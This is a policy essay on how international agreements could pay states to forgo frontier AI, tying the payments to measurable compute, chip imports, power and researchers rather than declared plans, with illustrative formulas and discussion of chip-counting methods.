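# Tying AI restraint payments to observable compute, chips and talent

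## What a restraint payment buys, and why declared plans are a poor basis for it

A restraint payment is money, technology or access that a state receives in return for not developing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Restraint payments are part of a wider set of proposals, most written since 2023, for international agreements that would ban or supervise the training of AI systems above a certain size. Such an agreement needs nearly every capable state to join, but some would lose more than they gained by joining. A payment could make up the difference. The most obvious guide to how much each state should get is the programme it says it was going to build, but the state writes that plan itself and could exaggerate it to get more.

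### What it takes to build frontier AI

Building frontier AI takes computing capacity ("compute"), electricity, skilled people and a lot of money. Compute comes from accelerators, which are chips, such as data-centre GPUs, built for AI work. Accelerators differ in performance, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing performance.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full draft treaty. MIRI wants governments to halt work on AI that far exceeds human ability. The treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what went into DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the paper counts as near the state of the art in August 2025.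 On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100-equivalent chips would take two years to reach that limit, 1,000 would take about twelve days, and 100,000 would take less than three hours. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion at that price, excluding buildings.

Each of those chips draws about 700 watts, which Scher and colleagues compare to the power use of an average American home, and a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much power as a small city. Skilled people are even scarcer. The same paper estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with a core that probably numbers in the hundreds. But a state that already has the chips and the people can build quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites one frontier data-centre facility that was built in about four months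 and a planned gigawatt-scale site that is expected to take twelve.

### What a state gives up

A state that agrees not to build frontier AI gives up the option of building it, whether or not it would ever have done so. Under MIRI's draft, this forgone option would cover only new general-purpose systems stronger than today's. Member states could still run existing AI models, train small ones without asking permission, and develop specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis.

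The value of that chance is uncertain, and estimates vary widely. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites economists who expect only a modest boost to growth and others who think governments should plan for far-reaching automation within a decade. It also describes a loss that has little to do with growth. A country without its own advanced AI may come to depend on countries that have it, and those countries could extract concessions as oil producers do.

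The option's value also varies widely between states. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would lose this lead under their agreement. A country with a few hundred accelerators and no experienced researchers has much less to sell, because it could not have used the option soon. Most of the variation in price therefore comes from what a state could do, and much less from what it hopes to do.

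### What existing proposals offer, and to whom

Three recent works come closest to describing a restraint payment. Dennis and colleagues list three things an AI-leading state could share: the resources for developing AI (computing power, data, talent, know-how), access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Much of their report is about sharing with low- and middle-income countries to support development, but one passage is about restraint. Leading states, which in early 2025 meant mainly the United States and China, could promise states further behind a share of their AI profits and useful technologies. If the promise is credible, a receiving state may do better to cut its own AI investment and take the share than to enter a risky race.

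The report acknowledges that a leading state might withdraw the benefits after the recipient has come to rely on them. Worse, in some models of AI competition, sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, which can tempt the follower into a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. This is a reason to make restraint payments in cash rather than in chips or training methods, but only a partial one, because the recipient can use cash to buy chips.

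MIRI's draft relies more on access. Scher and colleagues suggest encouraging reluctant states to join with "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and reserving sanctions for those that still refuse. Members could own, buy and manufacture AI chips under supervision. Non-members could not buy chips from members, and might provoke a hostile response if they built up their own. The paper fairly describes this as a positive incentive to join, but much of its force comes from the restrictions and risks that non-members would face.

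MIRI's plan provides for payments from governments to chip owners, but not between states. The draft treaty requires owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents to place them in monitored facilities, and governments may compensate owners who come forward. A government could buy the chips, or let owners keep control of them in a monitored building and offer inducements such as subsidised electricity. It could also buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret. Of the three works, this plan comes closest to paying by the chip, but the payments go to companies or people, and their purpose is to bring hardware under supervision. The paper also sketches steps that might lead to the treaty. An early one mentions pooled resources, from which countries could benefit without running a fully independent AI programme, but the paper does not say how to divide them.

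In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the proposals published since 2023 and find three kinds of incentive: a joint research institute for the signatories, AI resources and technology for states that are not at the forefront, and trade. The trade incentive comes from a proposal by Trager and others, in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues consider benefit sharing and trade the most promising, but the treaty they recommend includes neither. It sets a compute threshold, requires audits of models and developers above it, and obliges states to pause development when government safety institutes judge a model's risk unacceptable.

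The literature contains an argument for paying states, several possible forms of payment, and a scheme for compensating chip owners, but apparently no rule for how much a particular state should get.

Governments are even further from agreeing on limits to training, let alone payments for accepting them. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September 2026 that the two countries had agreed to regular talks. They plan to share testing methods and open a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) makes plain that the talks carry no commitment to slow AI development. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, just after Washington had tightened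 its limits on chip exports to China, the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

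### Two states, one announcement

Suppose the politics changed and somebody had a budget for restraint payments. To use invented numbers, states A and B each announce a national AI programme of 100,000 accelerators. A intends to build its programme. It has the engineers and has bought the land, and the finished programme would be worth $2 billion to it after costs. B has done nothing beyond a minister's speech and never intended to build anything, so it would lose nothing by cancelling.

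The payer cannot observe either government's internal plans, so it relies on their announcements. It offers $1 billion to any state that drops a programme of this size. A refuses because its programme is worth more than the offer. B accepts at once, and the payer spends $1 billion without preventing anything.

The payer could raise the offer to just over $2 billion. A would then accept, but so would B, and the payer would owe a little over $4 billion for stopping one real programme. Other states will notice, and if *k* of them make speeches like B's, the payer owes about 2 × (*k* + 2) billion dollars and still stops only A. The payer can't protect itself by assuming that half of all announcements are bluff and halving the price, because that drives away A, the one state whose restraint it wanted. Economists call this adverse selection. If the payment also rises with the size of the programme,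 both B and A have an incentive to announce 200,000 accelerators next time.

Some announcements come with a financial commitment, such as a budget approved by parliament or a contract with penalties for backing out. In those cases, the payer should assess the commitment and ignore the announcement, because the commitment is what makes the plan credible.

A better objection is that B also gives something up. It may have had no intention of building frontier AI this year, but an agreement would also bind the next government, which might want to. If B has the chips and the people, its giving up that option is worth paying for, even if the minister was insincere. If it has neither, there is little to buy. Either way, the payer has to assess B's ability to build frontier AI rather than the minister's sincerity, which it had no means of judging.

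### Counting what is there

The alternative is to base payments on ability, as measured by things that other states can observe. On a fixed day or over a fixed period, called the base date, inspectors establish how many accelerators a state has installed and how many it has imported, how much power its data centres can draw, and how many AI researchers work there. These figures form the state's baseline, which a formula converts into a payment. Each figure is a proxy for ability, which nobody can measure directly. Regulators of AI already work this way. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit the amount of computation.

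Under a measured baseline, a state that sincerely planned to start next year gets nothing, because it has nothing to count at the base date. The largest payments go to states that already have the most hardware, while much of the benefit-sharing literature focuses on states with the least. Buying restraint and sharing benefits will probably require separate payments.

Measurement also changes how states can cheat. Misreporting means making the measured count differ from what is really there. For example, B might own 5,000 working accelerators but declare 20,000, perhaps by filling racks with dead chips. Padding means acquiring real chips, power or staff to raise the baseline. If B buys 15,000 more accelerators before the base date, its declaration of 20,000 is true. The additional accelerators would cost nearly half a billion dollars at 2025 prices, but B may still profit if the payment is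 large enough.

Good inspectors can catch misreporting but not padding, which involves no false statement. Padding is also more dangerous. A state that lies about its chips wastes the payer's money, but a state that pads gets closer to being able to build frontier AI, with hardware it would not otherwise have bought. If it later leaves the agreement, it may keep that hardware. MIRI's draft would require a departing state to hand over or disable its chips first, and any payer ought to want the same condition.

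The verification schemes in the literature mostly assume that states will hide chips, since a cheating state would train on hidden ones. But a restraint payment gives states a reason to exaggerate how many they have. A state might even want to do both in turn, showing inspectors as many chips as possible on the base date and as few as possible afterwards.

### Three tests for an input

All this suggests three tests for anything that goes into the baseline.

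The measure should predict the ability to build frontier AI. Compute does this fairly well, as the training times above show, but the relationship changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after two years a ninth of the chips would be enough. Remote access to accelerators in other countries weakens the link further. A state that rents computing capacity abroad may be more capable than a count of its domestic chips suggests.

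Other states should be able to check the basis for a restraint payment. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and very large data centres are hard to hide. MIRI lists many methods for finding chips, but expects them to work much less well on small clusters.

The measured input should also be expensive to inflate relative to what inflating it would earn. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, while giving an existing civil servant a new job title costs almost nothing. Whether an input meets this test depends on the size of the payment. A chip that isn't worth buying to earn an extra $1,000 may be worth buying to earn an extra $50,000.

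A declared plan may carry some information about ability, but outsiders cannot check it, and a long plan is as easy to write as a short one. Measurable inputs are better evidence, though some are more useful than others. Electricity supply is visible from space, but it is not enough to identify a data centre, because an aluminium smelter can draw as much power. The few hundred people at the core of frontier development may be the best predictor, but they are far harder to count than buildings.

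## From measured inputs to a payment

Counting chips, megawatts and researchers does not by itself produce a sum of money. For that, the payer has to estimate what the state would have gained by going ahead. Roughly, this is the chance of reaching the frontier, times the value of being there, less the cost of trying:

*V* = *p* × *W* − *C*

*V* is the value of the forgone option, *p* the chance of success, *W* the value of a place at the frontier and *C* the cost of the attempt. A state that cares only about its own gain will refuse any payment below *V*. No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to contain such a formula. This one, its variants and the dollar amounts that follow are therefore illustrations.

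Say *W* is $400 billion and *C* is $60 billion. With a 50% chance of success, the option is worth 0.5 × 400 − 60 = $140 billion. At 15% it is worth nothing, because the expected gain equals the cost. A state with a lower chance would not try, and the payer owes it nothing.

The measured inputs mostly affect *p*, but they also affect *C*, which covers only what the state has yet to spend. A state that already owns its accelerators has a better chance and less left to spend, so each installed chip raises the payment through both *p* and *C*.

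*W* is the weak spot. Economists disagree widely about its value, and if each state reported its own figure, the exaggeration that a measured baseline is supposed to remove would return. The payer would do better to set one value for everyone, or tie it to a published statistic such as national income, even though that value will be wrong.

### Why the offer must match what building would bring

The closest worked-out theory is about nuclear weapons. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, a chapter of Spaniel's *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), models two rivals who bargain repeatedly with no fixed end. One can pay to build nuclear weapons, which would win it better terms later. The other can offer concessions to prevent this.

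The would-be builder holds back without any concessions if its rival could credibly attack first or if building costs too much. Otherwise, the rival immediately makes an offer "commensurate with the value of the program", and the would-be builder accepts. The deal lasts because the would-be builder would go back to building if the concessions ended. Both sides can gain because they can share the money saved by not building the weapons.

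Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) discusses an earlier version of the model and explains why the state does not take the concessions and build weapons anyway. The rival makes concessions in every period and would stop if the state built weapons, and the state would rather avoid the cost of building them. That cost also lets the rival offer a little less than the weapons would have won.

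For AI, this implies a yearly payment, because a state could bank a lump sum and start building the next day. At 5% interest, the $140 billion option above corresponds to $7 billion a year for as long as the restraint lasts. If the cost of trying rose from $60 billion to $160 billion, the option would be worth $40 billion and the yearly payment would fall to $2 billion. At a cost of $200 billion, the payment would be zero.

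Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a talk at Stanford, gave two reasons why such deals fail, one of which is uncertainty about the state's ability to build or about what it has already done. A payer who cannot tell strong candidates from weak ones may prefer an offer that some strong ones refuse. This is an argument for measuring first. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (2012) supports it by comparing a model in which states can arm in secret with one in which inspectors can verify what they do. The opposing government is more willing to offer payments in the model with inspections.

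The other reason is that a state may lose the option to build. A state that expects this also expects the payments to stop at that point, so it may build while it still can. Accelerators wear out or become outdated within a few years, and the countries that make them can stop selling them. A formula that recounted a state's chips every year, and reduced payments as they aged, would recreate this problem. Fixing the baseline at the base date avoids it, but means paying for hardware that has since become obsolete.

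*V* is probably too high for a state that is afraid of the technology. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading AI power and a follower, using assumed rather than estimated numbers. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 units of value from mutual restraint, 1.0 from a race, and 3.2 from advancing secretly while the other waits. Neither needs a payment to prefer the agreement to a race, but each could gain an extra 0.7 by cheating. Inspections may remove that temptation at lower cost than payments would. But a state that knows fear lowers its price has a reason to hide that fear, which can't be detected by counting chips.

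### Three ways to combine the inputs

The payer still has to estimate *p* from several measurements. For example, a state might have 50% as much compute as a frontier developer and 2% as much talent, and the payer might give compute a weight of 0.6 and talent a weight of 0.4.

A weighted sum adds the two: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.31. A weighted product uses the weights as powers: 0.5^0.6 × 0.02^0.4 = 0.14. The scarcest-input rule ignores the weights and takes the smaller number, 0.02. None of these indexes is really a probability, but treating them as one shows how much depends on the choice. With *W* at $400 billion and *C* at $60 billion:

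| | Weighted sum | Weighted product | Scarcest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at the start | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Index after doubling compute | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Option value at the start | $64 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Option value after doubling compute | $184 billion | $24 billion | 0 |

The weighted sum is an invitation to pad. It credits the new chips in full although the state has hardly anyone who could use them. Under the weighted product, doubling compute multiplies the index by about 1.5, so the chips earn much more for a state that also has researchers. (Whether either gain would cover the price of the chips is a separate question.)

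Under the scarcest-input rule, this state earns nothing by buying chips, but it has more reason to inflate its talent count. Doubling its share of researchers from 2% to 4% would double its index, whereas the weighted product would rise only from 0.14 to 0.18. Talent is the scarce input for a state with many chips, and it is easier to inflate than chips because the state can give more people research job titles.

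The most accurate rule depends on how well compute and researchers can replace each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An infinite elasticity gives the weighted sum, an elasticity of one gives the weighted product, and an elasticity of zero gives the scarcest input. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate it from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other.

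But frontier models were also growing, so testing an idea near the frontier took a bigger experiment each year, and the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. Once Whitfill and Wu allow for this, their estimate drops to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that compute and researchers are useless without each other.

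At an elasticity of 2.58, the state in the example would score 0.25, rising to 0.48 if it doubled its compute. At an elasticity of zero, it would score 0.02 even if it doubled its compute. The same dataset therefore supports both 0.25 and 0.02, a twelvefold difference. The dataset is also limited, with only 27 observations from four companies, and research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute throughout.

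Other evidence suggests that one input cannot easily stand in for the other. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points to Meta, which had plenty of compute and data but seems to have struggled partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* notes that the many ambitious attempts to catch up with the frontier have failed despite heavy spending, with xAI as a possible exception. On balance, the weighted product seems the least bad choice. It gives partial credit for an unbalanced build-up, which can become balanced later.

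### Where the weights could come from

The weights in the weighted product can also be estimated from spending data. If developers buy inputs in competitive markets and minimize their costs, each input's share of spending equals its weight. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses this form for compute and scientists, but warns that the results depend on how easily one can replace the other.

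A budget for a frontier attempt implies weights for compute and talent. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) estimates that a joint project by countries other than the United States and China would cost about $500 billion over four years. Around $275–300 billion of that would buy chips and data centres, and $65 billion would pay for seven founders, some 150 senior researchers and a technical staff of about 3,000. Counting only these two items, compute gets a weight of about 0.82 and talent 0.18. The cost figures are guesses, which Leicht expects to be right only to an order of magnitude.

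Company accounts would be better evidence, and an obvious source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even if Anthropic's staff cost as much as the $65 billion that Leicht allows for people, compute would make up more than nine-tenths of the total. However, Anthropic will use much of that compute to serve customers, which has little to do with reaching the frontier.

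Using Leicht's proportions, which raise the weight on compute from 0.6 to 0.82, doubles the example state's weighted product from 0.14 to 0.28, although nothing about the state has changed. The higher weight also makes it more attractive to pad the index with chips, because doubling the state's compute multiplies the index by nearly 1.8 instead of 1.5. Spending shares also reflect prices, so when chips are scarce and expensive, compute takes up more of the budget whether or not it has become more important.

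The weights could instead be estimated from data. Smith and Spaniel (2020), in *Introducing ν-CLEAR*, did this for nuclear proficiency. Earlier indexes added up a state's observable nuclear activities as if each were equally informative. Smith and Spaniel instead used a statistical model to estimate how informative each indicator is and how uncertain the final score is. A payer could use that uncertainty to see when two states' scores are too close to justify different payments. But while nuclear programmes have left decades of records from many countries, frontier AI has only a handful of developers, nearly all in two countries, which is too few to estimate much from.

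The weights will also change. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks, and the share that only humans can do shrinks as the technology improves. Leicht expects most workers at a frontier developer in 2027 to be AI agents, which run on chips. If that is right, the weight on human researchers should fall over time, though perhaps not to zero, since a small number of people still decide what to try.

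### Diminishing returns and minimum scale

In Gan's model, the pace of progress at a given level of capability rises with the square root of the compute used for research, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. The square root is an assumption, but diminishing returns of some kind seem likely.

A weighted product already includes much of the flattening. With a weight of 0.6, quadrupling compute multiplies the index by only 2.3. Taking the square root of compute before applying the weight would count the same effect twice. The weighted sum has no flattening, which is another reason to avoid it.

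Paying on the square root of compute alone would give blocs an incentive to split up. If 27 equal members of a bloc claimed separately, together they would receive about five times as much as the bloc would for the same chips. A weighted product whose weights add up to one avoids this, because a state that splits all its inputs in half gets two indexes, each half the size of the original.

At the lower end, a small attempt may have no chance of succeeding. Leicht's project needs about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips and 5–6 gigawatts of power. Abecassis and colleagues give lower figures for narrower items. They project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster of chips will cost $5.7 billion and $20.6 billion in those years. A programme also has to pay for failed experiments and the next model. Still,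 the gap between $20 billion and nearly $300 billion shows how uncertain the minimum is.

If the payer pays nothing below a minimum, states just short of it have a strong incentive to buy enough chips to reach it. Raising payments gradually above the minimum would weaken this incentive, but any formula that accounts for minimum scale will have a range where additional chips are unusually valuable.

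Leicht and Abecassis and colleagues both argue that a medium-sized country cannot reach the frontier alone but a coalition might. Five states with a fifth of the necessary inputs each would all score close to zero because each is below the minimum scale, but a payer that ignored them could face a joint programme a year later. If the coalition could not succeed without a particular member, the payer would only need to buy out that member, which Leicht expects the United States to attempt. Payments calculated state by state can therefore be too low for a pivotal member and too high for the others.

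### Which chips to count

Most accelerators are not being used for frontier research at any given time. Gan assumes that a developer going at full speed uses half of its compute to build stronger models, 5% for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. Arguably, only the half used to build stronger models belongs in the baseline.

But all three uses draw on the same chips. A state can move accelerators from customers to research without touching the hardware, so if only research chips earned money, it would reclassify as many as it could. Since the payment is for ability, it makes more sense to count every accelerator suitable for training. The exception would be chips that are much better at running finished models than at training new ones. Leicht gives Nvidia's H20 as an example.

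Counting chips that are busy serving customers need not overpay a country, because switching them to research would lose the customers' money, and that loss is part of *C*. The payer should include the market rental price of every accelerator in *C*, whether it is busy or idle. Otherwise a state that kept its chips idle would appear to give up less by using them for research, and would earn a bigger payment than a state that put its chips to work.

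Regulators face a similar problem. Many AI laws apply only to models whose development took more than a certain amount of money or compute, so developers want their totals to look small. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million, which left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that it used as a teacher. The paper recommends counting everything, including experiments, discarded versions and teacher models.

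A state claiming a restraint payment wants its total to look large. Counting all the compute it had used would reward it for running pointless experiments, so the baseline should measure installed capacity, not usage. They also recommend testing cost and compute separately, because a developer can shift one without the other. That principle carries over better, and a payer could likewise compare the chips a state declares with the money it can prove it spent on them.

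### How well compute predicts capability

All of this assumes that compute is good evidence of what a state can build. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most detailed test of that assumption. It uses data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separates the effect of compute from the effects of general technical progress, each company's own methods, and factors peculiar to a single model.

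At the frontier, compute accounts for 80–90% of performance. The training compute of the best models grew nearly 5,000-fold in the period, far more than anything else did. Across all 809 models, though, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance, and 45% among major developers. Ten times as much compute multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

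Even after allowing for company and release date, a model at the 90th percentile uses its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Compared with that, the difference between 40,000 and 60,000 accelerators in a state hardly affects *p*. An exact count may still be worth having, because the states will argue about it, but it makes the estimate of ability look more precise than it is.

The figures are more encouraging for the formula than they first look. It only has to be accurate for states with a real chance of winning, and those are near the frontier, where compute predicts best. But the 80–90% figure mainly reflects how the top models improved over time, so it is weaker evidence about which of two rivals with similar hardware would win. It is also based on the compute that went into each model, not the chips a country owns.

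The formula's biggest gap is algorithmic progress. The earlier figure, that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, is the lowest estimate in *The Closing Window* (2026). The highest is sixtyfold, and at that rate a state with a tenth of the necessary compute would have enough after seven months without buying anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a narrower range of twofold to sixfold a year, from a 2024 study.

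*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale, so frontier developers have gained far more from them than small ones. That makes compute a slightly better proxy, since the states with the most chips also gain the most from new methods. The paper also suggests that limiting compute may slow algorithmic progress.

In Gan's model, a state's option becomes more valuable during an agreement even if its algorithms do not improve. Both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips, and their compute doubles every six months. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch the paused leader, but after two years it would need only 5.7 months. A payment fixed at the base date would by then buy a much more valuable option at the old price. The payer must either raise the payment or stop the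 chips from accumulating. Stopping the accumulation is surely better, because it leaves less to pay for.

### Copied and open models

A state can also make progress using other people's work. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and its own research would move at only 13% of the leader's pace. This split follows from the model's assumptions about the follower's lag and catch-up time, and nobody has measured it directly.

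If this is roughly right, the same chips and researchers are worth different amounts depending on who else has joined the agreement. While the leader is advancing, a follower can stay close by copying it. Once the leader stops, the follower soon has nothing new to copy and has to rely on its own research. Its chance of passing the frontier falls, but the benefit of doing so rises because it would then be alone in front. A payer would have to decide which of these situations the formula describes. If the agreement includes the leaders, the formula should assume they have stopped.

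Open models, which anyone can download, are easier to handle. Casper and colleagues leave them out of a developer's compute total because they provide "a zero-effort floor" of capability. The same reasoning applies to *W*. A state that agrees not to build frontier AI keeps its access to open models, so it gives up only the frontier's advantage over them. The closer open models are to the frontier, the smaller the payment. Abecassis and colleagues report a lag of only three months for some capabilities, though they expect security agencies to block the release of the most powerful models.

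### Signed orders and grid contracts

In the earlier example of two announced programmes, State A is the sincere one. It still receives no payment under a baseline of installed hardware if its accelerators have not arrived, even though they may be only a few months away.

Plans alone are poor evidence, even when governments fund them. In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues treated the European Union's five planned AI "gigafactories", each with over 100,000 chips by 2027, as capacity that a joint project could use. By June 2026, Leicht was calling the scheme a good idea that the European Commission had watered down. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht also mentions a potential 3-gigawatt data centre in South Korea, planned so far ahead that its likelihood is hard to judge.

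Cancellation terms determine how much a signed order for chips adds to a plan. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC's reading of a SpaceX prospectus, reports that Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use a data centre in Memphis. That comes to about $45 billion over three years. But either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice, so the firm commitment is closer to $4 billion.

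This suggests crediting an order in proportion to what the buyer would lose by cancelling, though this rule is again only an illustration. If a state orders 20,000 accelerators at $30,000 each and would forfeit a 10% deposit, the order counts as 2,000 chips. The state has put $60 million at risk, or $30,000 per credited chip, so a fake order costs as much per credited chip as a real purchase. If the order counted in full, the same $60 million would earn credit for 20,000 chips.

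The rule is hard on State A, which intends to take delivery but gets credit for only a tenth of its order. Paying the rest on delivery would be fairer, but it would reward the state for acquiring chips the payer hopes it will do without. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often buyers of AI chips complete their orders. With such figures, the payer could raise the credit for the kinds of orders that are almost always completed.

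An order also means little if the seller's government can block it, so orders without an export licence should probably not count. Leicht considers export approval the hard part of getting compute for a new frontier project, because the chips come from an American company and the US government could refuse to let them leave the country.

A contract for a grid connection needs no foreign government's approval, and the connection will outlast several generations of chips, but the state could use the power for almost anything. Contracts for chips and power are more convincing together. A state that has ordered 20,000 chips but arranged power for only 5,000 will not be running them all soon, so the payer can limit the credit to 5,000 chips.

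## Counting accelerators and chip imports

The most important input to the formula is the number of accelerators a state has at the base date. Makers know what they have sold, and customs offices know roughly what has crossed their borders, but neither knows how many working chips a state has. The payer has to decide which state each chip belongs to, then combine several imperfect records to estimate the total.

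### Location, owner or user

Suppose an American cloud company owns 50,000 accelerators in a Malaysian data centre and rents all of them to a Chinese developer. Malaysia could claim them because they are located there, the United States because an American company owns them, and China because a Chinese company uses them. Without a rule assigning them to one country, the payer could pay for the same chips three times.

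Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. It can be unclear who the user of a chip is. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American computing infrastructure helps Chinese models to spread. If an American cloud company runs a Chinese model for a German customer, at least three parties could count as the user. For a restraint payment, the relevant user is whoever decides what the chips will train.

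The same split appears in the rest of the AI supply chain. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 137 positions that a country can hold. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of an activity shows that the government is in control.

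The payer cares about who controls the chips, because the payment is tied to the ability to build frontier AI. Malaysia could seize the 50,000 chips, but it would need people to run them and would probably struggle to buy more. China can use the chips only until the contract ends, and the United States could order the company to end it and put the chips to American use.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty for MIRI covers a similar case, in which a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. It makes each state responsible for stopping the part that happens under its jurisdiction. This overlap is useful for a ban, since one vigilant government may be enough, but it is a problem for a payment because three governments can each ask for a reward.

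American export controls now cover users as well as locations. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI noted that Chinese customers could generally rent computing capacity outside China. A rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Enforcing the rule should produce better records of who rents what, which a payer would also want.

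A state can inflate some of these counts more easily than others. Renting 50,000 chips for the month that includes the base date costs far less than buying them. Changing the owner may take only a new holding company, and the real owner can be hard to identify. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, gives the example of Megaspeed International in Singapore, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. It describes a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Changing the location is slower and easier to see, because it means shipping the chips or persuading somebody to build a data centre.

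Location is therefore the best starting point, but counting by location alone would credit the host state for chips that a foreign company could switch off. A stricter rule would credit a state only with chips that are on its territory and belong to its own government, companies or citizens. No state would then be paid for the 50,000 chips in the example. This would save money, but the agreement would still have to bar all three states from using those chips for frontier training.

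Whether compute is counted by owner or by location makes little difference for the United States. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 72% of the compute acquired since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The American share by ownership would probably exceed the share by location if other American owners were included, because American companies also build data centres abroad. The choice matters much more to the countries that host those data centres, where foreign companies may own most of the chips.

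### Sales records

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter but seldom says how many it has sold. Epoch AI therefore estimates the number by splitting the revenue between chip models and dividing each model's share by its estimated price.

The assumed price is the main weakness in estimating chip counts from revenue. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which implies 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch's model gives 2.54 million chips by October 2025, about 15% below the 3 million Huang disclosed.

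Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. For Google's chips, it starts from the accounts of Broadcom, which oversees their production, and estimates what each chip costs to make. For Huawei's chips, it combines outside analysts' estimates. The Huawei estimate matters for a restraint payment because China, one of the two states with the most to sell, uses Huawei's chips.

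Governments could get better figures by requiring manufacturers to disclose their financial records. MIRI's plan relies on this and calls for several years of sales records from chip makers and server builders, so that nobody would have to guess at prices.

Even exact sales figures would not give the number of chips in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers for somebody else. Assembly takes time, and installation can take weeks or months more. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) estimates that the world's AI compute is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 9% of all the compute ever sold is not yet running if chips go into use one month after the sale, and about 26% if they take three months.

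Epoch assumes that an accelerator probably lasts between three and six years, so some of those sold in 2022 may have stopped working, but they remain in the sales total. A payer that relied on sales records would therefore pay for chips that no longer work, as well as for chips still in transit.

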